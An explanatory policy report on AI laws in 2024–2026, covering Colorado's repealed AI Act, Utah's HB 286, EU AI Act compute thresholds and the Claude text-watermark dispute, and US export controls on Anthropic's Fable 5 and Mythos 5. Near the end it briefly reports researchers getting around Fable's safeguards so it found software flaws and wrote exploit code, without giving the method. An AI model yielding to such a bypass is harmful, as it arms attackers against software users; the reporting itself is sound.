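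"Banning" overstates the legal force of Colorado's AI Act, which imposed a duty to take reasonable care. A company could meet that duty and still end up with a biased result.

The quotation about differential treatment omits the word "unlawful". The act defined algorithmic discrimination as an "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Suppose the retailer's software scores applicants for a warehouse job partly on a lifting test, and fewer women pass. American employment law often allows such a test if the job requires lifting. In that case, the difference would not have been algorithmic discrimination under the act, and the retailer would have had no reason to falsify anyone's score. An unlawful test would already have violated older laws.

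Even with the word "unlawful" in the law, companies would have had to work out which disparities courts would accept, and a nervous one might have adjusted its scores to be safe. Trump's order says only that the law "may" force false results, so the claim is best read as a prediction about the law's effect, though it looks weaker once the omitted "unlawful" is restored.

Federal lawyers later dropped the "may". In a press release, the Justice Department (2026) quoted Brett Shumate, a senior official, on "laws like Colorado's that force AI models to produce false results". This misdescribes the act, because no clause required a model to produce a false result. His colleague Harmeet Dhillon referred to laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", which is more an insult than a description. The act did not prescribe what developers' models should say about race, sex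 or politics.

The department's legal argument was much better than its rhetoric. It objected that the act made companies guard against unintentional effects on protected groups, and that the act exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Both objections have a basis in the text, because "impact" covers unintentional effects and the definition excluded systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The department made the exemption sound wider than it was, since it covered attracting more applicants, not choosing among them. But whether a state may write even a narrow exemption of this kind is a serious constitutional question.

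xAI claimed that the act would make developers abandon the pursuit of objective truth in favour of Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. That fits the act poorly. A chatbot that somebody uses for conversation was not a high-risk system, whatever its opinions. xAI's Grok could have become one if an employer used it to screen applicants, but even then the developer's duty of care extended only to risks from the uses it had intended and contracted for. The complaint about vagueness was stronger, as it had been against New York's RAISE Act, because companies had to judge for themselves how much care was reasonable.

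The repeal can be explained without these misdescriptions. Polis had asked for changes 19 months before Trump's order, and legislators had already postponed the act. Legislators then removed the duty of care and the whole definition of algorithmic discrimination, which addressed both the accurate objections and the false ones, rather than adding a clause to reassure people about truthful outputs. The false claims may have added to the pressure, but the evidence does not show how much.

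### What Utah's bill required

Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House of Representatives, sponsored HB 286. The substitute version that a House committee endorsed, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), borrowed SB 53's main thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Developers above both would have had to:

- write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks
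- do the same for risks to children, if they ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users
- publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new model
- report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days
- send the office regular summaries of the risks from using models internally

The penalty was up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers would not have needed anyone's approval to train or release a model.

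In a few places the bill went further than California's SB 53. It protected any employee of a frontier developer who reported a serious danger through the proper channels, while SB 53 protects only some safety staff. It also treated any theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident, even if nobody was hurt. Its plans for protecting children had no equivalent in SB 53.

Fiefia made the bill sound slightly milder than it was. He told the committee that it would ask companies to "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe" and to report any incidents (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). But companies would also have had to follow their plans, and the state could have fined them if they did not. A supporter also understated the bill in the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), writing that it gave trial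 lawyers no "private right of action". Consumers could not have sued under it, but employees could have sued over retaliation and won double their lost pay.

### Why a disclosure bill failed

The committee approved the bill 8–0 on January 27, 2026 (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 12 the White House sent the Senate majority leader a memo opposing it. Apart from its heading, the memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House, 2026), is one sentence saying that the administration is "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

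The memo mentions none of the bill's requirements, so it can't have misdescribed them. Officials didn't suggest amendments either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported that a White House official had said Fiefia could do nothing to make him happy. If so, drafting the bill more carefully would not have helped. Fiefia replied that he hoped to find common ground, but that transparency and accountability "must be foundational to any responsible AI policy".

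The memo can't have caused the House to "circle" the bill, or set it aside. The House did so on February 5, a week before the memo's date, according to the legislative record in PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286* (2026). Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the circling came a few days after the memo, which conflicts with that record. Private pressure might have caused it. By Axios' account, White House officials began urging Fiefia to drop the bill around the start of February.

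The bill stayed circled until the session ended, and the House formally killed it on March 6. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). McKay had an interest in blaming Washington, but her explanation fits the record, because the bill had no recorded opposition in committee and stopped moving at about the time the White House intervened.

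One statement from the Utah debate does look like a misdescription. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the White House's concerns about states putting into law "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". The bill did not tell the federal government what to do. It let developers redact details that would endanger national security, and it excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Schultz may have meant that the federal government should be the one to regulate the most capable models, which is a reasonable opinion. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said instead that states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

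Schultz spoke about two weeks after the House had set the bill aside, so his remark can't explain that decision, though it might have helped keep the bill set aside. He was not generally hostile to state AI laws. In 2025 he had signed a letter against a proposed federal moratorium on them, according to FOX 13's *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in Big Beautiful Bill*.

Schultz also promised that the House would go ahead with Fiefia's other AI proposal, which would have prohibited companion chatbots from producing sexual content or encouraging suicide when talking to minors. PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026) records that the bill passed the House 68–1 before failing in the Senate, 12–15. The House thus passed a bill containing prohibitions but never voted on the transparency bill, which mostly required disclosure.

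The White House had more influence over Utah's Republican legislators than over California's Democrats, who had passed a very similar law five months earlier. HB 286 was also easier to stop than Colorado's act because it was still a bill. It died when the House left it off the agenda, while opponents of Colorado's act needed a lawsuit or a new statute. Florida's House speaker likewise said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws and would not bring up an AI bill that the state Senate had passed and Governor Ron DeSantis supported.

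Softening a rule's text can win over people who object to its requirements, and Colorado's replacement for its AI Act seems to have done so. It does much less to persuade people who don't want states to regulate AI at all.

### The patchwork argument

The administration's general objection to state AI laws is that they create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which makes it harder for companies to comply. This objection applies even if every state's law is mild and every critic describes it correctly.

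Suppose a thief copies a frontier model's weights but nobody is hurt. Under HB 286, the developer would have had 15 days to report the theft. California's law would not require a report, because nobody was hurt. The developer's lawyers would have to check the theft against both definitions, and meet New York's 72-hour deadline if it counted there. With 20 such laws, they would do this 20 times while dealing with the theft. Each state could then amend its law separately.

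Another complaint is that state AI laws can be undemocratic. A developer can't easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest large state may set policy for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there.

The patchwork argument is weaker against the frontier laws than it first appears, because Utah's bill and New York's act both followed California's closely. Axios suggested that the California and Utah measures together could have set something close to a national standard. Trump's order claims that the patchwork is especially hard on start-ups, but few start-ups have revenue of $500 million. The claim about start-ups is stronger against Colorado's 2024 act, which covered ordinary businesses that merely used AI for important decisions.

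A patchwork of state laws is also a reason to pass a national law rather than have none. Someone who fully accepts the patchwork argument could still want states to keep regulating AI until Congress acts.

### Preemption in late 2026

According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), Congress's attempts to preempt or suspend state AI laws drew criticism from both parties and some governors, and another attempt failed in November 2025. Trump signed his executive order three weeks later.

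News reports often exaggerated what the order did. Axios described it as an order "to override state AI laws", and Cabrera as one "preempting states from governing AI". But a president can't cancel a state law by signing an order. What Trump did was to tell federal officials to put pressure on the states:

- The Attorney General would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
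- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal law against deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

Legislators who believed the news reports might have thought it pointless to pass an AI bill. In fact, they could still pass one, but their state might be sued or lose money.

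The order told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might compel companies to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Disclosure laws are more exposed to this objection than many stricter rules because their purpose is to require speech. But the order also planned a national disclosure standard, which suggests that the administration objected to bills like HB 286 partly because states, rather than the federal government, would set the rules.

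The order also told White House officials to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but spare those on child safety. That exception did not protect HB 286, because it applied only to the proposed legislation and because much of the bill was about catastrophic risks rather than child safety. The administration published a legislative framework in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* treats the Colorado intervention as part of the same policy.

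A House draft of June 2026 offered more of a bargain, pairing disclosure duties for developers with a three-year bar on state laws. The federal duties would answer the objection that preemption replaces state laws with nothing. Whether the exchange would be a good one depends on how closely those duties matched California's and New York's, and on how much the states would want to change their laws during the three years. If Congress had passed the draft that summer, the states would have had to wait until 2029, a long time given that legislators in Utah and California both asked for yearly advice on updating the rules.

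By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law. Republicans remain divided, and in June two Republican candidates for Congress in Utah disagreed about AI regulation in a televised debate (KSL, *Utah congressional debate exposes GOP fractures over Trump's national AI strategy*, 2026). Fiefia has since ousted a sitting state senator and won a seat in Utah's Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

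## The EU AI Act's compute threshold and labelling duty

The European Union has a single AI law for its whole market, which is what critics of the American patchwork say they want. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties begin in stages. It combines outright bans, heavy product rules, safety duties for large models and light disclosure duties, so a statement that is true of one article can be false of another. In July 2026 the EU amended the act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Two weeks after the amendments took effect, a dispute broke out over a watermark that Anthropic had adopted to comply with the act's labelling rule.

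### Four kinds of rule in one act

| Part of the act | What it does | Highest fine | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Bans certain AI products and uses | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Since February 2025, with two bans added in December 2026 |
| High-risk systems (Article 6 and the rest of Chapter III) | Requires risk management, documentation, human oversight and a check before sale | €15 million or 3% | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
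| General-purpose models (Articles 51–55) | Requires documentation, plus safety work on the most capable models | €15 million or 3% | Since August 2025 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Requires companies to mark or disclose AI content and some uses of AI | €15 million or 3% | Since August 2026, with four more months for some older systems |

For large companies, the maximum is whichever figure is higher. A company that fails to mark AI-generated pictures therefore faces the same maximum fine as one that sells an unsafe hiring system, although the duties are very different.

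The high-risk rules come closest to licensing. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the act's requirements. Makers of hiring or credit software can usually do this themselves. Makers of some medical devices need an outside body's certificate, which works much like a licence.

The newest bans, usually described as a ban on "nudification" apps, are in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. An app designed for either purpose is illegal, but a general image generator is illegal only if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it, without much technical modification, and its provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

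For general image generators, the ban works much like a duty of care. A provider with good filters may sell its product even if a determined user occasionally gets around them, but it must correct misuse it learns about. The nickname leaves out these products, though calling the rule "a ban on image generators" would be false. The explanatory recitals at the front of the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), add that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the ability to generate images.

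### Why 10^25 is not a cap

Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to produce some paperwork, including technical documentation and a public summary of the model's training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Article 51 applies that label mainly to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order.

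Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model passing the figure or of learning that it will. The company in the earlier example, with 100,000 chips and a run starting on March 1, would pass 10^25 on March 3:

10^25 ÷ (4×10^19) = 2.5×10^5 seconds, or about 69 hours

But companies plan their computing budgets in advance. If this company had decided on a much larger run by February 1, its two weeks to give notice would have ended in mid-February, before training began, and it could have started training without waiting for a reply.

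The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, with its notification, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. For example, a developer that used 2×10^25 operations on an inefficient design and ended up with a model far behind the leaders could submit its test results. If the Commission found the arguments too weak, the extra duties would apply. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, so the amount of computation does not by itself determine whether those duties apply. It can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

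The extra duties are to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. They amount to a duty of care and a reporting duty. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the article does not make size a reason for doing so. Calling 10^25 a limit on model size would repeat Horowitz's mistake about 10^26.

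The text gives more support to a complaint about the cost of compliance. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $10.4 million in computing, against $104 million for 10^26. He assumed that each chip did twice as many useful operations per second as Meta's, so the lower figure might have been nearer $21 million. Many companies could afford either sum. Without calling the threshold a cap, Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more developers than it expected, and that they would spend "a lot of time dealing with government agencies".

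### What Article 50 requires

The act's transparency article contains four duties, which Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* sets out from the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. Two fall on providers, who develop AI systems, and two on deployers, who use them:

- Providers of systems that interact with people, such as chatbots, must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.
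- Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it.
- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must tell the people concerned.
- Deployers who publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI made them.

Article 50(2) requires AI output to be marked, but not with a label that readers can see. According to *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026), the duty has an exception for AI that assists with standard editing, and the Commission's example is correcting grammar.

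The duty to tell readers about AI-generated text is narrow. An AI-written novel needs no label, Stan notes, and neither does a news article written wholly by AI if a person reviews it and takes editorial responsibility. The rule for deepfakes is stricter. Greenberg Traurig points out that a deployer must label them even if it did not intend to deceive anyone. In the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), European broadcasters complained that the draft guidelines defined "deepfake" too broadly and would lead to over-labelling of trusted media. They were objecting to what the draft actually covered, while the Commission could still change it.

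Article 50 does not prescribe a particular kind of mark. The Commission supported a code of practice with more detailed commitments. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide by the law firm COBALT, describes the code as voluntary. Anthropic and about 190 others signed it in July 2026. Companies that do not sign must still mark their output.

### The dispute over Claude's watermark

Anthropic disclosed its watermark that August in an update to its help pages, without a product announcement, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*. The page called the mark imperceptible but did not explain how it worked. The technology blog Daring Fireball complained about this in *Anthropic Posts 'How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content'* (2026) and discussed the possibility of invisible characters. It also asked whether quoting marked text would make a person seem to have written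 with AI.

The company answered on August 14 in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). A language model writes by choosing each word from a list of likely candidates, and when several would do, a random number normally determines the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. The watermark adds no hidden characters, and the choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether they follow its pattern.

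Longer texts provide stronger evidence of a mark, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a text contains 200 places where the model had two equally good words, and the key picks one at each place. An unmarked text would match the key about 100 times by chance, give or take about seven. If a text matched 140 times, even after some editing, the chance of a coincidence would be less than one in ten million. Now suppose Claude corrected only six words in someone's essay. All six would match the key by chance in one of every 64 essays, which is far too often to justify accusing anyone.

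Daring Fireball then objected to the real method in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), arguing that the company was tampering with the choice of words. Some explanations made this sound worse than it was. Stan, for example, described a technique that divides the candidate words into two groups and pushes the model towards one. Anthropic says its method changes only the source of the randomness, so the model does not favour some words over others across a text.

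The evidence on quality mostly supports Anthropic. The company cites a test in which Google DeepMind, which developed the technique, gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no significant difference in their ratings. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, said quality suffers only in very short texts, below about 150 words. That exception supports the critics slightly, since people often ask for short texts.

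Anthropic went beyond Article 50's minimum by watermarking all text from supported models, including edits that the law exempts. The watermark can attach only to words that Claude chooses. A light edit contains few of these, so the policy affects proofreading less than readers might think from Stan's headline that their proofread email "gets one". A heavy edit could carry a detectable mark, and a translation would too.

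Anthropic also applied the mark worldwide, saying it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". Euronews' *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026) attributed the decision to the law. The word "expose" in the headline was also misleading, because readers can't see the mark and the company had not released a detector. In *Claude text watermarking*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka asked why the company couldn't mark text for European users only. A correspondent replied that the act covers providers in other countries if they offer a system in the EU or if people there use its output. An American customer's text can easily reach a European reader, so the law gave Anthropic some reason to mark text worldwide, though a weaker one for text that never leaves the United States.

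Some users were angry at Anthropic for going further than the law required. CREATe, a copyright research centre, reported complaints of this kind from small businesses and Reddit users, and fears among fiction writers that a misleading mark could ruin their reputations. Dozens of people said on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to a Business Insider story quoted by Slashdot. One was Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic, who said the watermark was his main reason. But Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* found no evidence that Anthropic was losing significant numbers of customers. The company's explanation that week still referred to "future Claude models", so people who cancelled were reacting largely to an announcement.

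### Whether the anger was misdirected

Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, thought people were right to be upset "but for the wrong reasons, aimed at the wrong target". In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), he had no sympathy for users who wanted to cheat and little for those who feared worse prose. He argued that if they used a machine to write, they should check the wording.

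Masnick worried that a watermark shows only whether someone used AI, not how they used it. A watermark check could give the same result whether a person asked Claude to tidy a paragraph or write the whole article, and people hostile to AI could use that result to accuse either person of cheating. In a follow-up, he repeated that he was particularly concerned for disabled people and people writing in a second language, who have good reasons to use these tools.

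Masnick blamed the EU for most of this, because it had written the rule to fight deepfakes, a threat he considered overblown. But he also criticised Anthropic, noting that the code did not require marks on text that a model had only cleaned up or translated. He accepted that separating such text from the rest would be difficult, but he thought a company that could build the watermark could probably limit it by region.

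Masnick's worry that the law could lead to false accusations is reasonable. Anthropic warns on its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, that a mark does not prove Claude was the original author, but accusers may not read the warning. However, Masnick overstated the danger when he wrote that people hostile to AI had "been handed a detector". Anthropic had not released one at the time, and by December it offered one only to selected organisations. Schools and the media can apply for it, so students face a greater risk of false accusation than people arguing with strangers online.

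Masnick's dismissal of deepfakes is the weakest step in his argument. He was thinking mainly of political deception, but the EU had just banned some sexual deepfakes because tools for making them were widely used. A watermark would do little for the victims, who already know the images are fake. That limit supports his doubts about labelling as a remedy, but not his claim that the problem barely exists.

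Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whose 2022 proposal led to this family of watermarks, was pleased that the law had passed but disappointed that the public still had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*). Wider access to such tools would satisfy Aaronson but make the false accusations Masnick describes more likely.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

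The European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026. The table compares the earlier rules with the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) and the final text, using the deadlines in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| | Before | Commission's proposal | As enacted |
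|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in fields such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | When standards or other support were ready, with a final deadline | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products such as toys and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | The same approach, with a longer transition | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking by generative systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | Six more months | Four more months |
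| Staff knowledge of AI (Article 4) | Companies take measures to ensure a sufficient level, "to their best extent" | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies take measures to support it |
| Sexual images made without consent, and child abuse material | No specific ban | No new ban | Two new bans, from December 2, 2026 |

The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in place, including the 10^25 presumption, and Article 50 took effect on schedule for new systems. But Article 4, which had applied since February 2025, now requires less of companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide to the amendments, therefore goes slightly too far in stating that nothing already in force was rolled back.

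The official reasons for the delays were practical. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance, and member states were late setting up the authorities and assessment bodies. According to the recitals, this made compliance more burdensome than expected. In its proposal, the Commission also cited competitiveness, and it estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. It had received 718 responses to a first round of consultations and 513 to a later call for evidence, and there was broad support for simpler rules.

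None of these reasons depends on anyone mistaking the act for a ban on AI or a cap on models. Even a company that understood the high-risk rules perfectly would have wanted to see the standards before having to comply. The Commission can still be criticised for calling its changes "technical in nature" and not carrying out a full impact assessment, because a 16-month delay matters a lot to someone rejected by a biased hiring system in the meantime.

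Article 4 is the one provision where a misreading may have affected the law's text. The recital explaining the change describes the old duty as "ensure AI literacy", omitting the qualification "to their best extent". The new article specifies that companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", but the old article had not required a guarantee either. Legislators may have added the sentence to reassure companies that had read the old article too strictly, although the recital also gives ordinary reasons for the change, such as the burden on small firms.

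The rest of the Omnibus does not look like a response to alarm about bans. Parliament and the member states added two prohibitions that the Commission had not proposed, kept a duty on companies that the Commission wanted to shift to governments, and allowed less extra time for watermarking than it had proposed. The row over Claude can't have influenced them, because it began after the Omnibus had taken effect. By early December, the row had not led the EU to repeal the marking duty either. The Commission defended the rule, and a spokesperson rejected the claim that it makes AI writing worse.

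Other descriptions of the act understate its duties or treat them as gone. Pangram Labs' *AI watermarking*, from a company that sells a rival method of detecting AI text, says that the labelling rules in Biden's order and the AI Act "were undone in 2025". Trump revoked the order that year, but the EU had only proposed delaying its rules for some systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause. A developer that believed Pangram and launched an image generator in September 2026 without marking its output would have been breaking the law.

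## Non-binding on paper: India's 2024 advisory and the US order of June 2026

Governments sometimes describe their rules as less binding than companies think they are. In March 2024 India's IT ministry told companies, in what it called an advisory, to get permission before offering some AI models. It dropped the demand two weeks later. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models. Ten days later his Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone.

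### India's permission requirement

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent its advisory to online platforms on March 1, 2024, shortly after officials objected to an answer Google's Gemini gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Platforms needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. They also had to label such models as fallible and report back to the ministry within 15 days.

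That is the wording of a licence, but the ministry had no obvious power to require one. It cited India's Information Technology Act and the rules made under it, neither of which set up an approval process for AI models. The advisory also didn't define "unreliable" or explain how to apply for permission. Still, it warned of penalties under the Act, and a platform that neglects its duties under the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post. A company might therefore be afraid to ignore the permission requirement even if it thought the requirement was invalid.

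Start-up founders took the advisory literally. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called it a bad move by India. Pratik Desai, whose company builds AI tools for farmers, said he had been a fool to think he could bring the technology to Indian agriculture. On March 4 the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote that only large platforms would need permission and that start-ups would not. The advisory's text contained no such exemption. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that still required labels but dropped the permission requirement.

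Some critics said India now required approval for AI models in general, omitting the advisory's words about testing and reliability. The omission made little difference, because no language model in 2024 was fully reliable. The minister's clarification departed further from the text than most of the complaints did. The outcry probably caused the retreat, and the doubtful legal basis made it harder for the ministry to resist, but the founders had not needed to misdescribe anything.

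### The early-access framework

The American order grew out of alarm about Mythos, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but called off the ceremony over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", The Next Web reported. He signed a revised version on June 2.

The revision was small. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, lists two notable differences. The government's maximum period of early access to a model fell from 90 days to 30 (some industry officials had wanted 14), which shortened the possible delay but didn't change the order's legal force. The Secretary of Commerce also joined the officials to be consulted. The Next Web described the review in the May draft as "mandatory", but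 BGR's comparison doesn't include a switch from mandatory to voluntary review, which would have been the biggest change.

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the review. They had to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order contains no compute threshold. Under the voluntary framework, a developer could:

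- ask the government whether a model in development was covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give its model to security firms on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1. The government could have it from August 2, 60 days before the public release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, warned clients about this longer delay. The order doesn't limit the partner phase, and it sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered.

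### What the disclaimer covers

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims mandatory licensing. Its opening words, "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize", matter more than the list of licences and permits that follows.

"In this section" limits the clause to section 3. "Construed to authorize" means officials can't cite section 3 as the source of a licensing power. The clause doesn't stop them from using powers they have under other laws, and section 5 of the order preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". One such power is the Commerce Department's control over exports, which comes from a 2018 statute.

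A developer could not have enforced the clause in court either, because section 5 also provides that the order creates no enforceable rights. A president who wanted to rule out licensing could have instructed every agency not to use any existing authority to require a licence for releasing an AI model. That instruction would have bound the Commerce Department until he withdrew it.

Trump gave up very little by signing section 3(c), which disclaimed the power to create a licensing scheme. An analysis in Just Security points out that he could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and that the order didn't invoke any.

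Lawyers differed in how carefully they explained this. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) correctly told clients that the disclaimer applied to "that portion" of the order. Fenwick wrote that the order "explicitly bars the government" from making the review mandatory, but the disclaimer only says that the section doesn't grant that power. The White House fact sheet, as quoted by the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions, says "nothing shall be construed" and omits the words "in this section". Someone who read only the fact sheet could reasonably have believed that the whole order ruled out licensing.

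### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of security partners. The company received a letter from the Commerce Department about both at 5:21 p.m. on June 12.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, describes the letter as an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell a single company, confidentially and immediately, that it now needs a licence to export something. Officials had used such notices fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. But the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this was the first time they had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

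The requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including people in the United States who were not permanent residents. It covered some Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off every user, including Americans.

The US order of June 2026 was legally a licensing requirement and did not order a general shutdown, but it worked as a ban because Anthropic could not comply on a Friday evening without closing the service. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described an order "to suspend all access" by foreign nationals and did not mention that the company could apply for a licence. This made its account of the order's legal force incomplete, although the omission made no difference to ordinary users.

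The department's power to do this is doubtful. Under the export regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or source code. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release, and notes that the department has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. It adds that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet restricted every foreigner. The department could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers.

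Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal basis at least plausible on its face. But he saw a bill that the House of Representatives had passed in January as a sign of weakness in that basis. The bill would extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if they already covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on June 23.

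The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later tested eight other models, including its small and much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, and says all of them reproduced the exploit.

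Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and users got the models back on July 1. His announcement that "A license is no longer required", quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, confirms that the letter had imposed a license requirement.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also promised government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. That is much of what the voluntary framework was meant to obtain. Anthropic had already let officials test models before release for nearly two years, so it might have agreed anyway. But according to the technology site Noqta, Lutnick's letter warned that the controls could return if the company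 broke its commitments, which would mean it was not choosing freely.

### OpenAI's preview and the unpublished framework

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

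OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 organisations after sending their names to officials and receiving the officials' feedback. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was acting at the government's request, as a short-term step while the two worked out the framework under Trump's order, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

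In early July the White House cleared a general launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and OpenAI scheduled it for July 9 (Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The restriction delayed the launch by about two weeks. No official had publicly cited a law that required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight.

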